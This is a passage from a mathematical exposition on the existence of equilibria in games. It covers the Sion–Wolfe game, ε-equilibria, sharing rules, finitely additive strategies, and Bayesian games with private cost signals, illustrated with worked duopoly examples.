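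Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Player 1's choice | x = 0 | 0 < x < 1/4 | x = 1/4 | 1/4 < x < 1/2 | x = 1/2 | 1/2 < x < 1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 expects | 3/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | −1/7 | 3/7 |

Player 2 cannot do better. Let q be the probability that y = 1 and r the probability that y < 1/2.

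- If q ≤ 4/7, player 1 can choose 1, which ties with 1 and beats everything else, and so earns 1 − q ≥ 3/7.
- If q > 4/7 and r ≤ 1/7, player 1 can choose 0, which beats 1 and loses only to numbers between 0 and 1/2, and so earns at least q − r > 3/7.
- If q > 4/7 and r > 1/7, player 1 can choose an x < 1/2 so close to 1/2 that y < x with probability above 1/7. This x beats those numbers and also beats 1. It wins with probability above 5/7 and earns more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

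The lower value is therefore 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7. At any mixed profile, the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. At least one of these gains is therefore at least 1/21, so no ε-equilibrium exists for ε < 1/21. This bound is exact, because if player 1 chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 and player 2 uses the strategy above, the expected payment is 8/21 and each player can gain exactly 1/21 by deviating.

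### The condition that fails

Carmona showed that the mixed extension is reciprocally upper semicontinuous but not payoff secure. The earlier example showed payoff security failing for player 2, but it also fails for player 1. Suppose player 2 chooses 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 1 can earn 2/3 by choosing 0, which ties with 1/2 and beats 1. If player 2 then lowers 1/2 to 1/2 − η, choosing 0 earns only 1/3. Player 1 could win for certain with a number between 1/2 − η and 1/2, but no strategy fixed in advance works for every small η, and player 1 can secure only 1/3.

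Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem for mixed strategies nearly covers the game. The payoffs jump only where y = x or y = x + 1/2, and weak lower semicontinuity holds with equal weights at every strategy strictly between 0 and 1, but it fails at the endpoints. For example, y = 1 ties with x = 1, but slightly lower values of y lose to x = 1, and no higher values are available. The all-pay auction has a similar failure at a bid of 1, which is harmless because a bid of 0 does at least as well. In the Sion–Wolfe game, however, y = 1 is the only choice that does not lose to x = 1.

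Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, showed that the game has a unique equilibrium when both players must choose multiples of 1/n, with n even and at least 4. Player 1 chooses 0 and 1/2 − 1/n with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. Player 2 chooses 1/2 − 1/n and 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. The expected payment is 2/5 for every such n. As n grows, 1/2 − 1/n converges to 1/2. The weak* limit of these equilibria is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could earn 3/5 by choosing 0, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 1/5 by choosing 1.

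If n is odd and at least 5, the grid omits 1/2 and the value is 3/7. The second line of ties, y = x + 1/2, also disappears. Aspect and Ewerhart tried three ways of restoring it by adjusting the payoffs slightly, which gave values of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2. The value 1/2 lies outside the interval from 1/3 to 3/7, even though the adjusted payoffs approach the original ones as the grid becomes finer.

A change to a single payoff can create an equilibrium. *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) changes the payoff at x = 1, y = 0 from 1 to 0. Both players choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each is then an equilibrium, and player 1 expects 1/3. In the original game, player 1 could earn 2/3 against this strategy by choosing 1. Boudreau and Schwartz attribute the new equilibrium to uniform payoff security, but the altered game still violates that condition.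 A replacement for y = 1 would have to beat every x between 1/2 and 1, as y = 1 does. Only y = 1 can, but it ties with x = 1/2 and loses to x just below 1/2, so it does not secure the tie against small changes in x.

### Accepting approximate equilibria

An analyst may be satisfied with ε-equilibria for every ε > 0. If a game meets the conditions that Reny's theorem places on strategy sets and payoffs, then payoff security and continuous value functions are enough for ε-equilibria to exist in pure strategies, as with the sellers whose costs differ.

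Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, credit this result to Reny, in an unpublished 1995 paper, and independently to Prokopovych in 2011. A proof can reuse the construction for Reny's theorem. At any profile x, payoff security gives each player i a strategy ŷᵢ that secures vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) − ε/2. Since vᵢ is continuous, ŷᵢ earns within ε of the best possible payoff at every profile in some closed ball around x. Finitely many such balls cover the set of profiles, and at each profile z player i may use any weighted average of the strategies ŷᵢ from the balls that contain z. By quasiconcavity, these averages also earn within ε of vᵢ(z₋ᵢ), so Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point that is an ε-equilibrium.

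Carmona gives an example of why the value functions must be continuous. Two players choose x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]. Player 1 receives 2 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 1/2, 0 if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If x₁ ≤ 1/2, player 2 receives 1 for choosing 0 and 0 otherwise. If x₁ > 1/2, player 2 receives 2 for choosing a number above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The game is payoff secure and quasiconcave. If x₁ ≤ 1/2, player 2's best reply is 0, but player 1 would then switch to a number above 1/2. If x₁ > 1/2, player 2's best reply is any number above 1/2, but player 1 would then switch to 0. So there is no equilibrium, and since payoffs are whole numbers, there is no ε-equilibrium for ε < 1 either. Player 1's value function is discontinuous, jumping from 1 to 2 as x₂ passes 1/2.

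Some games have ε-equilibria without being payoff secure. In a location game by Leo Simon and William Zame, customers are spread evenly along a highway of length 4 and go to the nearer of two psychologists. Player 1 chooses a point x in California, [0, 3], and player 2 chooses a point y in Oregon, [3, 4]. Player 1 attracts (x + y)/2 of the market if x < y, and they split it equally if x = y = 3. At (3, 3) player 2 receives 2 but can secure only 1, because player 1 could move slightly west. The game has no exact equilibrium, but (3 − 1/n, 3) is a 1/(2n)-equilibrium for every positive integer n.

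Bich and Laraki cover this game by relaxing better-reply security. Their condition applies only at profiles that are not limits of εₖ-equilibria with εₖ → 0. At those profiles, some player must be able to secure more than any limit payoff vector gives. This exempts (3, 3), the only profile in the location game where payoffs jump. If payoffs are quasiconcave and strategy sets are compact and convex, the relaxed condition ensures that ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0.

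None of these results applies to the Sion–Wolfe game. Its mixed extension is quasiconcave but not payoff secure, and its value functions are not continuous. In the example above, the most that player 1 can earn jumps from 2/3 to 1 when player 2 lowers 1/2 to 1/2 − η. No other existence result could apply either, because a zero-sum game has ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 only if its lower and upper values are equal, and in this game they differ.

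### Choosing payoffs at the jumps

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, argue that payoffs often jump because the economic problem leaves something undetermined, such as which seller indifferent customers choose. They therefore treat the rule that divides payoffs at these jumps as part of the solution.

**Simon and Zame's theorem.** Suppose a game has finitely many players, compact metric strategy sets and bounded measurable payoffs u. Then there are measurable payoffs q such that

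- at every pure profile x, the vector q(x) is a weighted average of limit payoff vectors at x, and
- the game with payoffs q has a mixed equilibrium.

Where u is continuous, u(x) is the only limit payoff vector, so q can differ from u only at discontinuities of u. If the sum of payoffs is continuous, q also preserves that sum, which is why Simon and Zame call q a sharing rule. In the location game, setting q(3, 3) = (3, 1) gives each psychologist the customers of their own state and makes (3, 3) an equilibrium. Bich and Laraki prove a version for pure strategies, in which payoffs must be quasiconcave and every q(x) must itself be a limit payoff vector.

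In the Sion–Wolfe game, the theorem allows player 1's payoff to be any number from −1 to 1 on the two lines of ties. Changing the payoff at x = 0, y = 1/2 from 0 to −1 is enough to give the game an equilibrium. Player 2 can then hold player 1 to 1/3 by choosing 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 1 can still guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Boudreau and Schwartz change the payoff at x = 1, y = 0, where it is continuous, so their change is not a sharing rule in this sense.

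However, other sharing rules give different results. If player 1 wins every tie, x = 1 wins against every choice by player 2, and the value is 1. If player 2 wins every tie, the value is 0, with player 1 mixing equally on 0 and 1 and player 2 mixing equally on 1/2 and 1. All of these are solutions under the theorem.

Khan and colleagues object that changing the tie-breaking rule changes the game. In an auction, for example, the rule is part of what the seller announces. They acknowledge that the choice of rule does not matter in some games, but showing this takes a separate argument. The objection is weaker in the location game, because nobody announces how customers choose between two psychologists at the same point, and the equal split was only the modeller's assumption.

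They also adapt an example by one of them, Maxwell Stinchcombe, in which a sharing rule removes a player's best option. Two players choose a₁ and a₂ in [0, 1]. Player 2 receives 2 for choosing 0 and a₂ otherwise, so 0 is strictly better than any other choice. Player 1 receives a₁ if a₁ > 0. If a₁ = 0, player 1 receives 2 when a₂ = 0 and nothing otherwise. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both receive 2. But player 2's payoff jumps at a₂ = 0, so a sharing rule can replace the 2 there with 0, the limit of the payoffs from nearby choices. It can likewise set player 1's payoff equal to a₁ everywhere. Both players then choose 1 and receive 1, although in the original game player 2 could double that payoff by choosing 0.

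### Finitely additive mixed strategies

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs and let players use the finitely additive probabilities that gave Wald's game an equilibrium. These assign a probability to every subset of strategies and allow a player to choose a number "just below 1/2", which means that every interval (1/2 − δ, 1/2) has probability 1. Ordinary, countably additive probabilities rule this out, because the intervals [0, 1/4), [1/4, 3/8), [3/8, 7/16) and so on would each have probability 0 while their union, [0, 1/2), had probability 1.

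**Theorem (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026).** Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies.

The theorem's strategy sets need only be nonempty, and there can be infinitely many players. An equilibrium is a probability μ on strategy profiles under which no player gains by switching to a pure strategy and the players choose independently, so that μ(B₁ × … × Bₙ) is the product of the individual probabilities.

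The proof for finitely many players resembles the finite-grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem. Let F contain finitely many pure strategies for each player, and let E(F, ε) be the closure of the set of ε-equilibria of all finite games whose strategy sets include F. By Nash's theorem, E(F, ε) is not empty. Any finitely many of these sets have a point in common, because one can combine their finite strategy sets and take the smallest ε. Finitely additive probabilities form a compact set if convergence means that the probability of every set converges, so some μ belongs to all the sets E(F, ε).

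For any pure strategy bᵢ, switching to bᵢ gains player i at most ε in each finite game whose set F contains bᵢ. Under this kind of convergence, the expectation of every bounded function converges, including discontinuous ones, so the same bound holds at μ. Since ε is arbitrary, the gain is at most 0, and μ is an equilibrium. With weak* convergence, passing to the limit in this way works only for continuous payoffs. The proof has to consider all finite sets F instead of a single sequence of grids, because no sequence of finite grids can include every number in [0, 1].

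The same argument shows that limits of ε-equilibria, as ε → 0, are finitely additive equilibria. In the location game, player 1 locates just below 3 and player 2 locates at 3, for payoffs of 3 and 1, respectively. This is the same outcome as under the sharing rule, but it doesn't require changing the payoffs at (3, 3).

For the Sion–Wolfe game, Khan and colleagues take finite strategy sets that eventually include every number and delete weakly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against some. If both players have the same finite set, player 1 is left with 0, the largest available number below 1/2, and 1, while player 2 is left with that same number, 1/2, and 1.

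| | y just below 1/2 | y = 1/2 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x just below 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players play their three strategies with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, as on Aspect and Ewerhart's even grids, and player 1's expected payoff is 2/5. Neither player can gain from a pure deviation because the limit now keeps "just below 1/2" separate from 1/2.

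If player 2 has a number closer to 1/2 than any of player 1's, player 1 is left with 0 and 1 and has an expected payoff of 1/3. If player 1 can get closer, the payoff when both players choose numbers just below 1/2 changes from 0 to 1, and the value rises to 3/7. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is not fully specified until the modeller decides which large finite sets the continuum represents, so a zero-sum game can have more than one value.

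### Fubini's theorem

With ordinary probabilities and bounded measurable payoffs, one can calculate an expected payoff by averaging over the players' choices in either order, by Fubini's theorem. The order can matter when probabilities are only finitely additive. Suppose each player in the Sion–Wolfe game chooses a number below 1/2 but, with probability 1, above any given number less than 1/2. If we fix y < 1/2 and average over x first, x is larger with probability 1, so player 1 wins and the expected payoff is 1. Averaging over y first gives −1, because y then exceeds each fixed x < 1/2 with probability 1 and player 2 wins. Aspect and Ewerhart regard this ambiguity as a drawback of finitely additive strategies.

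Samuel Karlin overlooked the problem in 1950 when he claimed a general existence theorem for zero-sum games on the unit square. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the players average in different orders and both expect −1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other authors have counted equilibrium payoffs optimistically and deviation payoffs pessimistically. In the pricing game, this lets both sellers receive the full monopoly profit.

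Khan and colleagues avoid averaging in stages by using one joint distribution, μ, to determine payoffs both in equilibrium and after a deviation. In a finite game the order of averaging does not matter, and each equilibrium is a joint distribution under which the players choose independently. μ is the limit of these distributions, and the choices remain independent because products of finitely many probabilities converge. Besides each player's own probabilities, μ specifies how often x is below, equal to or above y when both are just below 1/2.

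### The cost of finite additivity

As in Wald's game, the players' separate strategies do not determine their payoffs. The strategies are also hard to interpret as behaviour. A player cannot name a number that is below 1/2 but above every other number below 1/2, and proving that these strategies exist as probabilities on all subsets of [0, 1] requires a form of the axiom of choice.

The definition of equilibrium also becomes weaker, because it considers only pure deviations. In the equilibrium worth 2/5, no pure strategy of player 2 reduces player 1's payoff. But if player 2 switches to choosing just below 1/2 with probability 1, and closer to it than player 1, then player 2 beats both 0 and player 1's number just below 1/2, and player 1 expects only 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. With ordinary probabilities, a mixed deviation earns an average of what pure deviations earn, so it could not help player 2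 when no pure deviation does. Khan and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that such a deviation has no definite payoff until one specifies the limiting process behind it. On any given finite set, a player cannot choose to be closer to 1/2 than the available numbers allow.

They argue that these drawbacks are acceptable because security conditions exclude the games where the jumps matter most, and because ordinary equilibria can miss good outcomes even when they exist. In one example, player 1 chooses x in [0, 1] and an action α or β, and player 2 chooses y in [0, 1]. Both receive (2 − x)(2 − y) under α. Under β they receive 1.5(x + 1)(y + 1) if x and y are both below 1, and 0 otherwise. The only ordinary equilibrium has x = y = 0 and action α, with payoffs of 4 each. In a finitely additive equilibrium, player 1 chooses β, both numbers are just below 1, and both players receive 6.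 But ordinary ε-equilibria already approximate this outcome. If both players choose 0.999 and player 1 chooses β, they receive about 5.994, and neither can gain more than 0.003 by deviating.

The Sion–Wolfe game gives a better reason to use finitely additive strategies, since it has no ordinary ε-equilibrium for small ε. But the ordinary values still bound the payoff in any finitely additive equilibrium. Let w be player 1's expected payoff in such an equilibrium. No pure deviation earns more than w, so player 1's ordinary mixture of 0 and 1 can't either, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs from those two pure strategies. That mixture earns at least 1/3 against every y, so w is at least 1/3. The same reasoning with player 2's mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 shows that w is at most 3/7. Countably additive strategies are therefore enough to establish the range from 1/3 to 3/7, and a more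 precise prediction requires an assumption about which player can get closer to 1/2.

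## Private cost signals and continuous Bayesian games

The Sion–Wolfe game has no equilibrium because its payoffs are discontinuous. Private signals create a different difficulty even when payoffs are continuous, because strategies are then functions of the signal, and a set of functions is often not compact.

Suppose two firms again sell at the price 1 − q₁ − q₂, but each has a unit cost that it alone observes. The costs are independent and uniform on [0, 1/4]. Each firm chooses a quantity from [0, 1/2].

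A firm's profit is linear in its rival's output, so only the mean of that output matters. If the rival produces m on average, a firm with cost c expects

q(1 − q − m − c),

and its best reply is (1 − m − c)/2, which always lies between 1/8 and 1/2. The average cost is 1/8, so averaging the best replies over all costs gives m₁ = (7/8 − m₂)/2 and m₂ = (7/8 − m₁)/2. The only solution is m₁ = m₂ = 7/24, so in equilibrium both firms follow

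q(c) = (1 − 7/24 − c)/2 = 17/48 − c/2.

Output falls from 17/48 at a cost of 0 to 11/48 at a cost of 1/4. If both firms knew both costs, firm 1 would produce (1 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3, which averages 3/8 − 2c₁/3 over c₂. A firm with zero cost produces 0.375 on average when its rival knows its cost, but only 17/48 ≈ 0.354 when the rival does not. A rival that can see the low cost reduces its output, which leaves more of the market to the low-cost firm.

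Costs may also be correlated. Suppose their joint density, relative to independent uniform costs, is

1 + ρ(8c₁ − 1)(8c₂ − 1), with −1 < ρ < 1.

Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, solve a two-firm game with this kind of correlation. For the firms here, the same method gives

q(c) = 7/24 − 3(c − 1/8)/(6 + ρ).

When ρ is positive, output falls more slowly as cost rises, because a firm with a high cost expects its rival to have a high cost too, and so to produce less.

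These formulas exist because best replies are linear in cost. For other payoffs, we can prove that an equilibrium exists in two general ways, by allowing random strategies or by looking for strategies that vary continuously with the signal.

### Distributional strategies

A behavioural strategy lets a player randomise after each signal. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985) describes the same behaviour with a single joint probability distribution of signals and actions. Let Tᵢ be the set of player i's signals and Pᵢ the distribution of the signal tᵢ. A **distributional strategy** is a probability distribution μᵢ on pairs (tᵢ, aᵢ) in Tᵢ × Aᵢ whose marginal on Tᵢ is Pᵢ.

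If we draw a signal and then draw an action from the behavioural strategy at that signal, the joint distribution of the two is a distributional strategy. Conversely, the conditional distribution of aᵢ given tᵢ recovers the behavioural strategy, except possibly on a set of signals with probability zero. In the equilibrium with independent costs, each firm's distributional strategy is the uniform distribution on the line segment from (0, 17/48) to (1/4, 11/48).

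The set of distributional strategies is convex, because an average of two distributions with marginal Pᵢ also has marginal Pᵢ. It is also weak* compact if Tᵢ is a complete separable metric space and Aᵢ is a compact metric space. For the two firms, Tᵢ × Aᵢ is compact, so every sequence of distributions on it has a weak* convergent subsequence. In general, for any ε > 0, some compact set of signals K has probability above 1 − ε under Pᵢ. All distributional strategies have marginal Pᵢ, so they all assign probability above 1 − ε to the compact set K × Aᵢ. Prokhorov's theorem then implies that every sequence of them has a weak* convergent subsequence. The limit also has marginal Pᵢ, because the expectation of any bounded continuous function of tᵢ is constant along the sequence.

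The set of pure strategies is not compact. For example, suppose a firm divides [0, 1/4] into 2k equal intervals and produces 0 and 1/2 on alternate intervals. For k = 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., any two of these strategies differ at half of all costs, so no subsequence of the functions converges. The corresponding distributional strategies do converge, but to one that is not pure, because it chooses 0 or 1/2 with equal probability at every cost.

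### Absolute continuity and Milgrom and Weber's theorem

Information is absolutely continuous if the joint distribution of the signals has a density f with respect to the product of their marginals. Independent signals have f = 1, and the correlated costs above have f = 1 + ρ(8c₁ − 1)(8c₂ − 1). The condition holds whenever there are countably many signals. It fails, for example, when two players observe the same continuously distributed signal.

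Let uᵢ(a, t) be player i's payoff, averaged over anything that the signals t = (t₁, …, tₙ) leave unknown. Absolute continuity lets us write the expected payoff as

Uᵢ(μ₁, …, μₙ) = E[uᵢ(a, t) f(t)],

where the expectation treats the pairs (t₁, a₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ) as independent draws from μ₁, …, μₙ. The density moves all the dependence between signals into the payoff. For the firms with correlated costs, firm 1's expected payoff is then the expectation of

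q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)(1 + ρ(8c₁ − 1)(8c₂ − 1)).

Firm 2's strategy affects this only through E[q₂] and E[(8c₂ − 1)q₂]. Both are expectations of continuous functions under μ₂, so they converge when μ₂ converges weak*.

Milgrom and Weber consider Bayesian games with finitely many players, signals in complete separable metric spaces, compact metric action sets, and bounded, measurable payoffs that are continuous in the actions. They prove that such a game has an equilibrium in distributional strategies if information is absolutely continuous.

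*Proof.* The only step that remains is to show that expected payoffs are continuous. In general, f may be unbounded and uᵢf need not be continuous in the signals. But for any δ > 0 there is a finite sum S(a, t) of products such that

- each factor is a bounded continuous function of one player's signal or one player's action, and
- the largest difference between uᵢ(a, t)f(t) and S(a, t) over all action profiles a is at most δ on average, when the signals are independent draws from P₁, …, Pₙ.

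This follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for the actions and from approximating integrable functions of the signals on average by continuous ones. If every player's strategy converges weak*, the expectation of S converges. This expectation differs from the expected payoff by at most δ at every profile, because every distributional strategy of player j has the same marginal Pⱼ. Since δ is arbitrary, the expected payoff converges too.

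Expected payoffs are also linear in each player's own distributional strategy, so the Glicksberg–Fan theorem gives an equilibrium, as in the proof of Glicksberg's existence theorem. ∎

The fixed marginals are essential to this proof. Without them, a player's strategies could concentrate on signals where S is a poor approximation.

In the quantity game the theorem gives a pure equilibrium, because each firm's expected profit is strictly concave in its own quantity and so has only one maximiser at each cost. In other games the equilibrium may require randomisation. Milgrom and Weber also prove theorems on pure equilibria, on pure ε-equilibria, and on how the set of equilibria changes with the parameters of the game. The alternating strategies above suggest how pure strategies can replace random ones, since a firm that alternates between 0 and 1/2 on very short intervals of cost looks to its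 rival much like a firm that chooses between them by tossing a coin.

Reny points out that the weak* topology on distributional strategies also lets us apply conditions like better-reply security to Bayesian games with discontinuous payoffs, such as auctions.

### Signals without a topology

Relabelling the signals does not change a game, even if it moves nearby signals far apart. Some signals have no natural distance between them, such as a consultant's written reports on a firm's costs. Yet weak* convergence of distributional strategies depends on which functions of the signal are continuous.

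Erik Balder removed this dependence in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (1988), which works directly with behavioural strategies. In that paper, a sequence of player i's strategies converges if E[φ(tᵢ)h(aᵢ)] converges for every bounded measurable function φ and every continuous function h. The set of behavioural strategies is compact under this convergence if we treat strategies that agree at almost every signal as the same. The proof that expected payoffs are continuous still works, with measurable functions of the signals in the sum S.

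Each Tᵢ therefore need only be a measurable space, and the signal function σᵢ from states to signals need only be measurable. Payoffs must still be continuous in the actions, and information must still be absolutely continuous. When the signals lie in a complete separable metric space, Balder's convergence is the same as weak* convergence. This is because any bounded measurable φ can be approximated as closely as we like, on average, by a bounded continuous function, and the average difference is the same for all the player's strategies.

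Players can also disagree about how signals are distributed. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, replace absolute continuity of information with a condition on beliefs. There must be one distribution ν, under which signals are independent, such that if an event about the other players has probability zero under ν, each player also gives it probability zero, whatever their own signal. The proof draws the signals from ν and multiplies each payoff by the density of that player's beliefs, much as the density f entered the payoffs above.

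For example, suppose firm 1 believes the costs are independent, while firm 2 believes they are correlated with ρ = 1/2. No joint distribution produces both sets of beliefs, but the independent uniform distribution can serve as ν. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 17/48 − c/2 and firm 2 produces 67/192 − 11c/24. Firm 2's output varies less with its cost because only firm 2 thinks its cost is correlated with its rival's.

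### Strategies that vary continuously with the signal

The other argument avoids random strategies altogether. In the game with independent costs, a firm's best reply (1 − m − c)/2 falls by half of any increase in its cost, whatever its rival does. Every best reply is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/2, and we can look for an equilibrium in the set K of functions q from [0, 1/4] to [0, 1/2] that satisfy

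|q(c) − q(c′)| ≤ |c − c′|/2 for all costs c and c′.

K is convex because averaging two such functions preserves the inequality. Define the distance between two strategies to be the largest difference between their quantities at any cost. K is compact under this distance by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem.

By the diagonal argument used for Glicksberg's theorem, any sequence of functions in K has a subsequence that converges at every rational cost. For any ε > 0, there are finitely many rational costs such that every cost in [0, 1/4] is within ε of one of them. Any two functions far enough along the subsequence differ by at most ε at these costs. The difference between two functions in K changes by at most ε when c moves by ε, so these two functions differ by at most 2ε everywhere. The subsequence therefore converges uniformly, and its limit satisfies the same Lipschitz inequality.

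The argument depends on the common constant. Without it, a sequence of strategies could equal 1/2 at low costs and 0 at high costs, and fall between the two over shorter and shorter intervals around 1/8. Each strategy would be continuous, but the limit would jump at 1/8, so no subsequence would converge uniformly.

**Schauder's theorem.** A continuous function from a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a normed space to itself has a fixed point.

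This is the Glicksberg–Fan theorem for the case where φ(x) is always a single point and the space has a norm. Here the function maps each pair of strategies in K to the firms' best replies. If a rival's output changes by at most d at every cost, its mean output changes by at most d and the best reply by at most d/2, so the function is continuous. Its fixed point is an equilibrium in Lipschitz strategies.

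Meirowitz (2003), in *On the existence of equilibria to Bayesian games*, introduced this approach for general Bayesian games. The theorem directly assumes that best replies are equicontinuous, meaning that the same bound on how much actions change between nearby signals applies to all best replies. According to Guo, Xu and Zhang (2017), in *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games*, Meirowitz thought this condition was likely to fail or be hard to verify. Later work therefore derived equicontinuity from conditions on payoffs and beliefs.

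### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Su and Xu assume that signals and actions lie in compact convex subsets of Euclidean spaces, that each player's payoff is strongly concave in the player's own action, and that beliefs about the others' signals are Lipschitz in the player's own signal. When actions are numbers, strong concavity with constant λ > 0 means that the marginal payoff from a player's own action falls at a rate of at least λ as that action rises. In the quantity game the marginal profit is 1 − 2qᵢ − qⱼ − cᵢ, so λ = 2.

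A change in a player's signal can affect the marginal expected payoff directly, as a higher cost does, or by changing beliefs about the others. Suppose the direct effect is at most N per unit of signal and the marginal payoff never exceeds G in absolute value. Suppose also that beliefs are Lipschitz in the signal with constant γ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event. Then the marginal expected payoff is Lipschitz in the signal with constant κ = N + 2γG.

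Let a and a′ be a player's best replies at signals t and t′, and suppose that both lie inside the action set. The marginal expected payoff at signal t is zero at a, so by strong concavity it is at least λ|a − a′| in absolute value at a′. At signal t′ it is zero at a′. The change of signal must account for the difference, so

λ|a − a′| ≤ κ|t − t′|.

Best replies are therefore Lipschitz with constant κ/λ. The same bound holds at the boundary of the action set, where inequalities replace the first-order conditions. With independent costs, γ = 0 and κ = 1, so the bound equals the constant 1/2 found above. When costs are correlated with ρ = 1/2, we have γ = 1, G = 1 and κ = 3, so the bound is 3/2. The equilibrium strategy is less steep, with a slope of −6/13, but the existence proof needs only a finite bound.

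Guo and colleagues had already used strong concavity, but compared payoffs instead of marginal payoffs. They showed that the change in a best reply is at most proportional to the square root of the change in signal. This bound is enough to apply the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, although it allows strategies to be arbitrarily steep over short distances.

Ordinary concavity does not guarantee a continuous equilibrium. In an example by Guo and colleagues, player i receives a₁a₂tᵢ, where the signals are independent and uniform on [−1, 1] and the actions lie in [0, 10]. This game has a discontinuous equilibrium, in which each player chooses 10 after a positive signal and 0 after a negative one, and a continuous equilibrium, in which both always choose 0. If actions must be at least 1, each player strictly prefers 10 after every positive signal and 1 after every negative one, so every equilibrium strategy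 jumps at the signal 0.

A jump in beliefs can also rule out a continuous equilibrium. Suppose the two firms draw their costs independently from the same uniform distribution, which is on [0, 1/8] or [1/8, 1/4] with equal probability. Profits are still strongly concave. A firm with a cost below 1/8 knows that its rival also has a low cost, and produces 11/32 − c/2. A firm with a cost above 1/8 knows that its rival has a high cost, and produces 35/96 − c/2. As cost rises past 1/8, output jumps from 27/96 to 29/96 because the firm expects its rival to have a higher cost. Milgrom and Weber's theorem covers this game, since the joint distribution of signals has a density relative to the product of its marginals. This density is 2 on the two squares where both costs are low or both are high, and 0 elsewhere.

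### Uniqueness

Su and Xu also use the contraction theorem to show when the equilibrium is unique. Let τᵢⱼ be the most that player i's marginal payoff can change per unit change in player j's action, and let λᵢ be player i's constant of strong concavity. The ratio τᵢⱼ/λᵢ bounds how strongly i's best reply responds to j's action. There is exactly one equilibrium if the matrix of these ratios, with zeros on the diagonal, has a spectral radius below 1. Under this condition, the effect of any initial change dies out as the players repeatedly respond to each other.

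In the two-firm game both ratios are 1/2, so the spectral radius is 1/2 and the equilibrium is unique, as it was without private costs.

With two players, the equilibrium is unique if the product of the two response ratios is below 1. In one of Su and Xu's examples, the ratio is 2 for player 1's response to player 2 and 2/5 for player 2's response to player 1. If player 2's action rises by 1, player 1's falls by up to 2, and player 2's then rises by up to 4/5. Each round of responses shrinks the change, so the equilibrium is unique, although the example fails an earlier uniqueness condition by Guo and colleagues.

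For three firms with constant unit costs, the spectral radius is 1, so the condition fails, as it did when the firms knew each other's costs. The equilibrium is still unique, and each firm produces 9/32 − c/2. If each firm also has a production cost of kq²/2 with k > 0, then λ = 2 + k and the spectral radius falls to 2/(2 + k), so the condition holds.

Su and Xu also treat games in which higher actions by one player raise the others' best replies. Suppose two firms set prices between 0 and 2, and firm i sells 1 − pᵢ + pⱼ/2 units. If both firms start by charging 2 whatever their costs and repeatedly switch to best replies, their average prices fall to 1.063, then 0.828, then 0.770. If they start from 0, average prices rise to 0.563, then 0.703, then 0.738. In games of this kind, the sequence that starts from the highest actions converges to the highest equilibrium, and the one that starts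 from the lowest actions converges to the lowest. The contraction condition also holds in this example, so both sequences converge to the same equilibrium, p(c) = 11/16 + c/2.

Under the contraction condition, a small error in the assumed distribution of signals changes the equilibrium only slightly. Su and Xu bound the change using the Kantorovich distance between beliefs, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one belief into the other. Suppose an analyst takes the two firms' costs to be independent when in fact ρ = 1/2. Beliefs are then wrong by at most 1/48 in this distance, so the bound implies that predicted quantities are wrong by at most 1/96. The actual error is at most 1/208.

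### Almost every signal or every signal

A distributional strategy does not determine what a player does at signals with probability zero. Suppose a firm produces 17/48 − c/2 at every cost c except exactly 1/8, where it produces nothing. Its expected profit is unchanged, and the strategies are still an equilibrium under the definition that uses expected payoffs before the signals arrive. However, a firm with a cost of exactly 1/8 would want to deviate.

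Continuous strategies avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a continuous strategy that maximises the expected payoff in advance is also optimal at every signal. A player who could gain by deviating at one signal could also gain at all nearby signals, which together have positive probability. Kojevnikov and Song require optimality at every signal from the start because, without a common prior, players may disagree about which sets of signals have probability zero and can be ignored.

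The distinction matters more for approximate equilibria. Suppose one firm produces nothing when its cost is below 0.0025, which happens with probability 0.01. This lowers its expected profit by only about 0.00125, so the strategies form a 0.002-equilibrium before the firms observe their costs. But after observing such a cost, the firm could gain about 0.125 by producing. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, call the weaker concept a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium and the stronger one a Bayesian ε-equilibrium.

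### Comparing the arguments

The table treats contraction separately because it does not need continuity in the signal.

| | Distributional strategies | Lipschitz strategies with Schauder | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sets | Compact metric | Compact and convex | Compact and convex |
| Payoffs | Continuous in actions | Strongly concave in own action | Strongly concave, with limited effects of others' actions |
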